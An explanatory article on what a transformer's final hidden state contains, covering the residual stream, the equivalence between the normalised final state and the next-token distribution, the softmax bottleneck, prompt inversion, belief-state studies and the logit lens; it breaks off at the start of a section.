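# What the Final Hidden Layer of a Transformer Contains, and Where Next-Token Predictions Form

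## The final hidden layer and the questions asked about it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Each token in the text has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the network's layers revise in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The model computes next-token probabilities from the hidden state after the last layer, called the final state.

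Because the prediction depends on this one vector, the final state may seem to contain everything the model has made of the text. On this view, it is a rich summary of meaning and may even contain, in compressed form, the whole continuation the model is about to write. A separate claim is that the next-token prediction has already formed well before the last layer. Northeastern's *Week 1*, an early unit of a university course on how language models work internally, teaches a version of this claim, that intermediate layers "encode evolving predictions that we can decode and inspect".

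Neither claim determines whether the other is true. The final state could contain a lot of information about meaning even if the prediction formed halfway up the stack. It could also contain little more than a set of scores for one word, even if the prediction formed only at the very end.

### One prompt, from text to next word

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which Northeastern uses as its running example. The model should continue with "trumpet".

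A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Real tokenisers sometimes split a name into pieces, but we assume here that each word stays whole, which gives four tokens. Each number then selects a row of the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, say these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The starting vector, h_0, depends only on the token and, in many models, its position in the text, so the h_0 at "the" contains no information about Miles Davis.

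The layers have to bring that trace in, and each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with the "key" vector of every position it may draw on, and uses the comparisons to give those positions weights that add up to 1. The head takes the weighted sum of the hidden states at those positions, multiplies it by learned matrices and adds the result to the current position. The second part, the feed-forward part, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a common reading of this step as a memory lookup, in which the first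 matrix detects patterns and the second supplies a vector to add for each pattern found.

For the prompt at hand, one can picture a head at "the" fetching something from "Davis" and "plays", after which a feed-forward step adds a vector that favours brass instruments. (That is an illustration. Which components do what in a real model is a matter for experiment.)

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole layer in one line:

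h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, a_l is the attention update and f_l is the feed-forward update. In the usual design, the feed-forward part takes h_(l−1) + a_l as its input, so it can use what attention has just added. In Northeastern's variant, both parts take h_(l−1) as input, but the sum has the same form.

The plus signs matter a good deal. A layer does not replace the vector; it adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at one position the residual stream, and treat it as a channel through which layers communicate: each layer "reads" by applying a linear map to the stream and "writes" by adding its output back. Whatever a layer has added stays there unless a later layer removes it, for instance by adding its negative. Unrolled over all L layers, the final state is just the original embedding plus every update made along the way:

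h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + f_1) + (a_2 + f_2) + … + (a_L + f_L)

Causal masking restricts attention in these models so that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The mask does this by setting the weights of later positions to zero. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a text, and without the mask it could copy the answer from the next position. So the hidden state at "plays" can depend on "Miles" and "Davis", but the hidden state at "Davis" can't depend on "plays". The hidden states of the first three words would therefore be the same if the prompt went on for another page.

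Attention in layer l also draws on the states that earlier positions hold after layer l−1. If we picture the model as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer, information moves up and to the right. It never moves down during a single pass, so no attention head reads a final state.

After the last layer, the model turns the state at "the" into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

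The function norm normalises the vector. Its older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each number. Llama 2 and other more recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions, the vector's overall size doesn't affect the result, so doubling every number in it would change nothing. (Many formulas in the literature, including the one in the *Primer*, leave out normalisation for simplicity.) W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row of learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, called its logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the corresponding number in the normalised state and adds up the products. "Trumpet" gets a high logit if the normalised state points in roughly the same direction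 as the "trumpet" row, though the row's length also affects the logit.

Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "trumpet", "piano" and "banana", with logits 4, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

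The network outputs a probability distribution over tokens, and a sampling rule outside the network picks one. The rule could always take the most likely token or draw at random according to the probabilities. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, most systems use temperature sampling, which divides the logits by a chosen number, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would change the three probabilities above to about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, making the draw more predictable. The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text, the model runs a new column for it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

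### Which vector is "the last layer"?

People use "the last layer" for at least three different vectors: the input to the last layer (h_(L−1)), its output (h_L), and the normalised output, norm(h_L). The input and output differ by one full layer of computation. The output and its normalised version differ by the normalisation, which discards the vector's size, so a measurement that depends on size can give different results for the two.

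Software adds to the confusion about the final hidden layer. In *Last layer hidden state*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, a user notes that the small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers but returns 13 hidden states, because the list starts with the embedding. The user asks whether the last one is taken before or after the final normalisation. The *Transformers documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's widely used software library, warns that the last entry in the list does not always match the output named "last hidden state", because some models normalise or otherwise process the last hidden state before returning it.

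"Final state" means h_L, the output of the last layer before normalisation, and "normalised final state" means norm(h_L). The example prompt produces four final states, one for each token. The first three yield predictions for words already in the prompt. Unless otherwise stated, "the final state" means the one at the last position, here "the".

### What it means for a vector to contain something

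The claim that the final state "contains" a text's meaning or its continuation can mean three things, and each requires different evidence.

A fact is recoverable from a vector if the vector determines it, however much computation is needed to extract it. It is readable if a simple decoder can extract it. For example, the date 20 July 1969 determines that the day was a Sunday, but hardly anyone can see that by looking at the date. The weekday is recoverable but, for most people, not readable. It is readable for someone who has memorised the conversion rule, so readability depends on the person or decoder reading it.

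Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn that dependence into a definition. Fix a set V of permitted decoders, for example all linear ones. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, that any decoder in V can reach when predicting Y from X. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The information about Y that these decoders can get out of X is the difference:

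I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V includes every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, and it corresponds to "recoverable". With a restricted V it corresponds to "readable". (Xu and colleagues say "usable", a word too close to "used" to be safe here.)

Unlike Shannon's measure, the restricted measure can increase through computation alone. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it until it is decrypted. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies this to neural networks, whose learned representations can hold more usable information about a label than the input does, but never more Shannon information. So when a decoder does better on layer 20 than on layer 5, the network may only have put information that was already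 in the text into a form the decoder can use.

"Used" is a stronger word than either. The model uses a piece of information if changing that information inside the network changes the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, study this question with strings of nested brackets. To choose the right type of closing bracket, a model needs to know which bracket opened most recently and is still open, but not how many brackets are open. That number might be perfectly readable from a hidden state even if the choice doesn't depend on it. Sharma and colleagues make the same distinction for the logit lens, which applies the model's own final readout to an intermediate state. The lens can show that something is readable at a layer, but only an intervention can show that the prediction depends on it.

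*Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains how an outside decoder may succeed where the model's own decoder, W_U, fails. When the model chooses between two answers, say "is" and "are", its preference depends on the hidden state only through the difference between the two corresponding rows of W_U. An outside decoder can learn any direction that separates the two cases. If the hidden state separates them along a direction that the difference between the rows does not pick up, the information is available but the model does not express it.

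In such a case, the logits may still contain the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1, let the final state equal Z, and let the logits for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model answers 0 every time and is wrong whenever Z is 1. The second logit still determines Z exactly, and the information is lost only when the model chooses the answer with the highest logit.

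### Probes, patching and KL divergence

Researchers train probes to find out what information can be read from hidden states. A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that learns to predict a property from these states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, and is then tested on new examples. A probe with enough capacity may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer already present in the state, so careful studies compare it with a baseline, such as the same probe trained on randomised labels. Even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, and is no evidence that the model uses the property the probe predicts.

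Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Researchers run the model on "Miles Davis plays the" and on "Glenn Gould plays the". They then repeat the first run, but after some layer they replace the hidden state at "Davis" with the one at "Gould" from the second run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If "piano" now overtakes "trumpet", the patched state carried information about the player that the later layers used. Researchers can also replace a state with zeros, an average over many texts or a noisy version of itself. Zeros and noise are riskier because they can push the model into states that it never reaches on real text, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

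Both patching experiments and comparisons between layers need a measure of how far one prediction lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over the vocabulary,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes the value. It also registers differences that a comparison of top choices misses. The two three-word distributions above, before and after the change of temperature, both put "trumpet" first, yet the divergence of the second from the first is about 0.145 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For the claim that predictions form early, this matters: an intermediate layer may already favour the right word while its distribution is still some way from the one the model finally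 gives.

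## What the architecture and the training objective require of the final state

No attention head reads a final state, as the grid of layers and positions showed. The model uses each final state only to compute the next-token probabilities at its position.

In the example text "Miles Davis plays the trumpet in", the model has to predict "in" at "trumpet". It can use information from "the" to do so, but only from the states computed there before the last layer's output. The model uses the final state at "the" only to predict "trumpet".

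The same holds when the model generates text. The final state at "the" affects the rest of the answer only through the token sampled from the probabilities it produces. Replacing that state with a different one that produces the same probabilities would leave the rest of the answer unchanged, as long as the same token is sampled.

### Losses on later tokens bypass the final state

Training lowers the model's loss. At position i the loss is ℓ_i, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient of a loss with respect to a hidden state measures how much a small change in that state would change the loss. Writing h_L(i) for the final state at position i, we have

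∂ℓ_j / ∂h_L(i) = 0 for every j > i,

because no later prediction depends on h_L(i). For lower layers this gradient is generally not zero. The loss on "in" can push h_(L−1) at "the" towards containing something that helps to predict "in", but it puts no such pressure on h_L.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a state can come to hold information useful for later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes a feature because it is useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In "breadcrumbs", the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later. Only pre-caching depends on gradients from later losses, so Wu and colleagues tested for it by training models with those gradients cut off, which they call myopic training.

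They built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a random switch z_n, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_(n−1)) + … + sin(10x_(n−10))] + (1 − z_n) · x_n.

So sin(10x_n) is of no use at position n, but it may be needed at any of the next ten positions. With the switch on a tenth of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a normalised error of 0.016. Its myopic counterpart reached 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. Linear probes recovered sin(10x_n) from the ordinary model's state after the first layer, where the second layer's attention could read it for later positions.

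The final state at position n still contained the value, although no later position could read it there. It also contained several earlier inputs, each in its own direction. Wu and colleagues describe these terms as left over in the residual stream and "cleaned up only by the output unembedding". Pre-caching seems weaker in ordinary language. Their experiments found little of it in small models like GPT-2, though it was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

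The final state can therefore hold information that is useful only for later tokens, simply because no layer removed it. This isn't guaranteed, since a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes too strong a claim when it describes the additive updates as ensuring that information survives across depth.

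In the sine task the output is a single number, so the readout could depend on only one of the 128 directions in the state. A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which leaves far less room in the state for content that doesn't affect any logit.

### The normalised final state and the logits

The logits are z = W_U s, where s is the normalised final state, a list of d numbers, and z has one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. V is usually much larger than d. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) puts the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 100,277 tokens and, based on an outside estimate, its states at about 4,600 numbers.

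With so many more equations than unknowns, one can normally solve for s. The exact condition is that W_U has full column rank, which means that no direction except zero gives all-zero logits. In that case

s = (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ W_Uᵀ z,

and the normalised final state and the logits determine each other.

Softmax then removes one thing, a constant added to all the logits. The ratios between probabilities keep the rest:

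log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · s,

where w_i is the row of W_U for token i. Nazir and colleagues use this to get from probabilities back to the state. They take d such log-ratios, all against the same reference token, and prove that the result is a linear transformation of s. If the matrix of row differences is invertible, no information is lost. In practice their method worked better with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary, probably because some of those have nearly dependent rows.

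A small example, leaving out normalisation, shows how to compute probabilities from a state and then recover the state from them. If the state is (2, 1) and four tokens have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the logits are 2, 1, −2 and −1, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.696, 0.256, 0.013 and 0.035. The logarithm of 0.696/0.013 is 4, apart from rounding. The rows of those two tokens differ by (2, 0), so 4 is twice the state's first number, which must be 2. Similarly, the logarithm of 0.256/0.035 is about 2 and equals twice the second number, which must be 1.

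Now suppose the state has a third number, say 7. If all four rows of W_U have a 0 in third place, the 7 has no effect on the logits, and W_U no longer has full column rank. If all four rows have a 1 there, every logit rises by 7 and softmax removes the change. If only the first token's row has a nonzero third entry, and that entry is 0.001, the token's probability rises from 0.696 to 0.698. The 7 is then recoverable, but only from probabilities given to at least three decimal places. Even with full column rank, W_U can give almost no weight to some directions, so two states may lie far apart along such a direction and still yield almost the same prediction.

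On the way from h_L to s, normalisation has already discarded the vector's overall size and, in the case of LayerNorm, the mean of its numbers. (Implementations add a tiny constant before dividing, to avoid division by zero. Strictly speaking, the size therefore leaves a trace, but a negligible one.)

Apart from these losses, and provided that no direction in W_U raises all the logits equally, the final state contains exactly the information in the next-token distribution. The state can still be a rich summary of the text, even though it is equivalent to a set of scores for one token position, because there are V scores, most of them for tokens with almost no chance of coming next, and together they can hold a lot of information about the text.

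### The softmax bottleneck

The equation z = W_U s also limits which distributions a model can produce. In the four-token example, the logits of the first and third tokens always add up to zero, as do those of the second and fourth, so p_1p_3 = p_2p_4 for every state. No state can give the first and third tokens a probability of 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each, even if those are the correct probabilities.

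*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) works out the general case using a table A with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. Each cell holds the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. The model's own table of logits is the product of two matrices, one holding a d-number state for every context and the other holding the rows of W_U, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) can't exceed d. Softmax ignores a constant added to all of a context's logits, so a table of logits that gives the true probabilities in every context can differ in rank from A by at most one. If d < rank(A) − 1, the model must therefore get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however powerful the layers below are.

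That natural language has such a high rank is a hypothesis, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that word choice depends finely on context. For instance, "North" is likely to precede "Korea" in an article on international politics but not in a textbook on American domestic history. They also built a model that averages several softmaxes, which removes the limit. On a dataset of a billion words, it lowered perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by more than 5.6 points. Their models were recurrent networks with states of a few hundred numbers. The limit is presumably less severe for states with thousands of numbers, though d is still far smaller than V.

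If d numbers are too few to represent even the next-token distribution, any other information in the final state competes with it for space. The loss rewards using every available direction to predict the next token, and reserving a direction for later tokens does not reduce the loss at that position.

### Recovering the prompt

Even so, a single next-token distribution can reveal much of the text that led to it. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token distributions before and after the swap. The KL divergence approached zero as the distance from the swapped word grew, but the probabilities, stored with 16 bits each, still differed. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, so the remaining differences were mainly in the unlikely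 ones.

They then trained a second language model, with 222 million parameters, to reconstruct prompts from the distributions that Llama-2 7B produced. They collected 2.33 million prompts and set aside one per cent for testing. The second model recovered 27% of the test prompts word for word. It reproduced a question about the benefits of mindfulness meditation exactly, but reconstructed a request for an essay on emotions in decision-making as a request for one on empathy. Names were harder to recover, and a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* was reconstructed as one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

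The equivalence above implies that a method for recovering prompts should work as well from the final state as from the distribution. Nazir and colleagues confirmed this by compressing each distribution to roughly the size of a final state before trying to recover the prompt. From one generation step, they recovered 27.0% of Llama 2 prompts exactly, compared with 26.6% for the earlier method, which used full distributions.

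So the final state contains more about the prompt than its top few predictions would suggest. But the decoder that extracts this information is itself a language model, trained on more than two million examples, and it can fill gaps with text that is typical of prompts. Morris and colleagues report that it exactly recovered only 10.5% of coding requests and 6.3% of a set of human-written chat prompts, both of which were kinds of prompt outside its training collection. Recovery was also poor unless the decoder had almost the entire next-token distribution.

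Prompts are much easier to recover from the distributions of several generation steps than from one. Nazir and colleagues exactly recovered 3.2% of coding requests to Llama 2 Chat using one step, and 60.5% with an inverter that used 64. They explain the difference by suggesting that some parts of the prompt may not become apparent until later in the answer. The model may also repeat parts of the prompt outright. Such a delay is consistent with a final state specialised for its own next token. The rest of the prompt remains available in the lower layers and appears in the output when a prediction depends on it.

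In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim about what is recoverable. They prove that different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last position. The theorem applies to prompts, which are sequences from a finite vocabulary. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, because normalisation and other components can map different vectors to the same result.

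The proof treats the squared distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. If every component is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of landing in the exceptional set. Gradient descent can't map a set of weights that has volume into one that has none, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

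Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, where two different prompts give the same state. They found none in any layer among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for counting them as identical was 0.000001. In a harder test, they extended each of the ten prompts with the closest states with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

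The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but a computer stores finitely many bits. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must share a state. Those prompts may well be gibberish, but a stored vector can't be literally lossless for prompts that long.

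### Identifying the prompt does not make the continuation readable

The prompt and the model's weights determine the probability of every possible continuation. If the model always picks the most likely token, they determine the continuation itself. In that case, a final state that identifies the prompt also determines the continuation, and in this sense the whole answer can be recovered from one vector before any of it is written.

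To recover the answer from the final state, one would have to find the prompt that produces that exact state and then run the model on it. The answer is recoverable this way, but that gives no reason to think a simple decoder could read it off the vector.

Finding the prompt from hidden states is hard. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, reconstructed 20-token prompts to GPT-2 Small without error in about 28 seconds each, but it needs the hidden states at all positions in a layer. It tries tokens in the first position until the resulting state matches the given one, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. Each state is therefore used to identify only one token, given the ones before it. The theorem implies that the final vector alone is enough in principle to determine the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to do this from that vector to future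 work.

Injectivity also isn't specific to the final state. In the collision tests, states at the last position already differed after the first layer, long before the model could have composed an answer. Injectivity therefore can't show that the last layer contains a plan for the continuation.

### Two bits that look alike for one step

A vector useful for predicting the whole continuation would have to separate texts that call for different continuations, even when they call for the same next token. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief state as a vector from which some procedure can sample the entire rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes it as a sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future. Hu and colleagues prove that a model can predict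 the next token perfectly even if the input to its output head is not a belief state.

The random-random-XOR process shows why. It produces bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is their XOR, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose we know where a group starts and have seen its first bit. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But after a 0, the next two bits must be 00 or 11, and after a 1 they must be 01 or 10.

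A model that has just seen the first bit can predict the second perfectly without distinguishing whether the first was 0 or 1. If W_U has full column rank and no direction that raises all logits equally, equal next-token probabilities imply equal normalised final states, so a perfect predictor's normalised final state must be the same in both cases. The first bit is needed one step later, because a second bit of 1 makes the third bit 1 if the first was 0, and 0 if the first was 1. A transformer can still predict the third bit correctly, because attention at the second bit can use a lower layer's state at the first.

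Predicting more tokens would not necessarily help. The second and third bits are each 50/50 regardless of the first bit, and only the two together reveal it. Hu and colleagues prove a matching result for models that predict each of several later tokens separately. Both theorems show that such a predictor can exist, not that trained models discard the information. Hu and colleagues also propose a training objective that does require a belief state.

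### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked at what training actually produces. They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, simple random sources that move between a few internal conditions and emit a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a list η of probabilities, one for each condition the source might be in. This list is the observer's belief state, and after a new token x Bayes' rule updates it to

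η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**).

Entry (i, j) of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that a source in condition i emits x and moves to condition j. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The XOR process has five conditions: ready to start a group, first bit 0, first bit 1, third bit due to be 0, and third bit due to be 1. Observers who don't know where the groups start spread their probabilities over several of these conditions, which gives 36 distinct belief states.

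Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 64 numbers per state to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from hidden states to belief states. For a source called Mess3, which has three conditions and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The linear map reproduced this fractal from the final state alone. When they shuffled the pairing between inputs and belief states, the mapped points collapsed to a single point.

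For the XOR process, however, the final state gave a poor fit, as did every other single layer. The authors recovered the belief states only when they joined the states from all layers into one long vector. Distances between belief states in this representation closely followed the true ones (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). A regression on all layers has several times as many inputs as a regression on one, which tends to improve any fit, but that alone would not explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.31.

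The difference between the two sources is what one would expect from the equivalence between states and predictions. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, note that in Mess3 the belief state and the next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent. Finding the fractal in the final state is therefore not evidence that the state contains anything beyond next-token information. In the XOR process, the belief state contains more than the next-token probabilities, and the final state didn't capture all of it. The architecture left room for the missing distinctions, because with two tokens and 64 numbers per state, W_U ignores at least 62 independent directions. Training didn't preserve the distinctions there in a form that a linear map could recover.

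Shai and colleagues argue that two pasts with the same next-token probabilities may need different predictions later, so a model that doesn't distinguish them will eventually predict less accurately. A recurrent network passes a single state from step to step, so that state has to contain everything needed for the future. Shai and colleagues conjecture that a transformer has to hold this information somewhere across the layers at each position. This is only a conjecture, because later positions can consult all the earlier ones. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing belief states linearly, and they did not test whether their own models used the information they found by regression.

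Later work explains some of the mechanism. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the step that builds the right geometry by moving information among beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on random walks compute a sufficient statistic of the past in one stage and turn it into a predictive distribution in another. If language models work similarly, the richest summary of the text would come before the last layer.

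Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts were sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, chosen because the language models learned to predict their output well from the prompt alone. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the hidden Markov model and the language model. In three of the four families of hidden Markov models, the belief state contains more information than the next-token probabilities, and the probes recovered that extra information too. The fit became good in the early to middle layers and stayed good in later layers, unlike in the small XOR model. One possible reason is the large vocabulary. Two beliefs that give the same odds for the letters F and Q can still produce different logits for some hundred thousand other tokens,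 with almost no effect on the loss.

The paper also reports interventions on the directions its probes had identified. Patching and steering along these directions left predictions about as accurate as before, while substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse, so the models use this part of the state. But the interventions were judged by the next-token distribution, which depends on the belief state in any case, so they don't show whether the information beyond the next token affects later predictions.

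## The logit lens: reading a prediction from every layer

All hidden states in a transformer have the same length, so the readout that turns the final state into next-token probabilities can also be applied to the state after any earlier layer. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in a post called *interpreting GPT* and named the method the logit lens. It requires no training or labelled examples.

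### The procedure

1. Run the model once on a text and save the hidden state h_l after every layer l, at every position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, W_U and softmax to each saved state: p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l)).
3. Compare each p_l with p_L, the distribution the model actually outputs at that position.

For the last layer, the formula in step 2 is the one the model itself uses, so p_l is exactly the model's output. For a lower layer, p_l is what the model would output at that position if the remaining layers added nothing to the vector.

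Researchers usually show the results as a table with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell contains the most probable token, and its colour represents a number. According to *PatchLens* (2026), this number is typically a probability, a rank or an entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is). Reading up a column shows how the prediction changes from layer to layer.

There are three common ways to judge how close a layer has come to the output. One can check whether its top token is the one the model finally puts first, see how highly it ranks that final token, or compute the KL divergence between its distribution and the final one. They can disagree. Take the three-word vocabulary from the jazz example and suppose the lens gives these (invented) readings:

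| State read | "trumpet" | "piano" | "banana" | Top token | Rank of "trumpet" | KL(final‖layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | trumpet | 1 | 0.33 |
| Layer 30 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.03 | piano | 2 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | trumpet | 1 | 0 |

The answer is the top token at layer 20 but no longer at layer 30. Layer 30's distribution is still much closer to the final output than layer 20's, as measured by KL divergence, because it assigns almost no probability to "banana".

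In all three cases the standard is the model's own final prediction, which may not be the word that comes next in the text, so a layer can match the output and still be wrong.

### GPT-2's guesses, layer by layer

Nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the lowest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Later layers produced shallow guesses, which had the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some token positions skipped a stage.

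The early guesses were often wrong but plausible. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the first guess completed the word as "autoreceptor" and a later one as "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was first "million" and finally a comma, although the abstract has "billion".

By the middle layers, the candidates had usually narrowed a great deal. The token that the final layer ranked first was often already near the top, even if the order was still wrong and the probabilities were off. This finding is behind the popular claim that a language model can make a good guess at the next word halfway through its layers. The claim seems fair for these passages, but nostalgebraist plotted only a handful and gave no averages.

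*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the lens to a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. The top token was correct 0.7% of the time at the embedding, 5.0% after the fourth layer and 10.8% after the seventh. No layer could get near 100%, because text is often unpredictable. The layer at which a word reached the top varied widely. "Lincoln" was the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer on, but "moon" overtook "planet" only in the eleventh layer, and in a sentence about the speed of light, "second" reached the top only in the twelfth.

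A correct token may also rank highest at an early layer and then lose that rank. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) gave a 12-layer GPT-2 questions and several documents, one of which contained the answer. It recorded the first layer at which the correct token ranked highest and the layer from which it stayed there. The gap was larger on average when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at the beginning or end. Looking only for the first layer at which the answer ranks highest will therefore date the prediction too early.

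### What happens to the input token

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the lens roughly returns the input token when applied to the starting vector h_0, with a probability close to 1. After one layer, it no longer did. KL(final‖layer) dropped abruptly at this point and then declined smoothly over the remaining 47 layers. Nostalgebraist concluded that the model immediately converts the input into a rough prediction and then refines it, rather than keeping the input.

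Two readers objected in the comments, and nostalgebraist added a correction. KL divergence isn't a distance and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a state can move much closer to the output by this measure without moving equally far from the input. The starting point also exaggerates the drop, because a distribution with nearly all its probability on the input token has almost none on the tokens the final output favours. Its divergence is therefore enormous, and almost any more spread-out distribution would have a far lower one.

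In the other direction, KL(input‖layer) still jumped after the first layer, but by far less. Similarly, the input token's rank often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257. How well a token was preserved depended on its context, and the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across layers.

So the input token soon stops being the lens's top reading, but it may still be present in the state. The collision tests by Nikolaou and colleagues also suggest this, since different prompts kept producing different states in every layer.

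### Copying "plasma"

One of nostalgebraist's examples shows why this matters. The prompt begins with a sentence about how sometimes, "when people say plasma", they mean a state of matter. A second sentence, about what they mean at other times, stops right after the same four words.

At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma". The model only has to continue a repetition, since "when people say" has already occurred word for word, but the lens ranked "plasma" far down the list until the last few layers.

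At the first "plasma", by contrast, the input token kept an unusually high rank through the layers, so attention from the second "say" could retrieve the word from that earlier position. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved at the first mention of GPT in the other passage.

The example doesn't show when attention copied the word. Attention may have copied it only in the late layers, or earlier but in a form that W_U doesn't decode. The lens shows when the state began to favour "plasma" as an output, which could be later than when the information arrived.

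Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method is only one way of extracting information from the activations. Some of that information may not be visible in scores over tokens. Kongmanee similarly points out that a poor lens reading at a layer doesn't mean the answer can't be decoded there by other means. The lens tests whether one particular decoder can read the information. That decoder is a natural choice because it is the model's own, but the model never uses it on intermediate states.

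### Why it works at all

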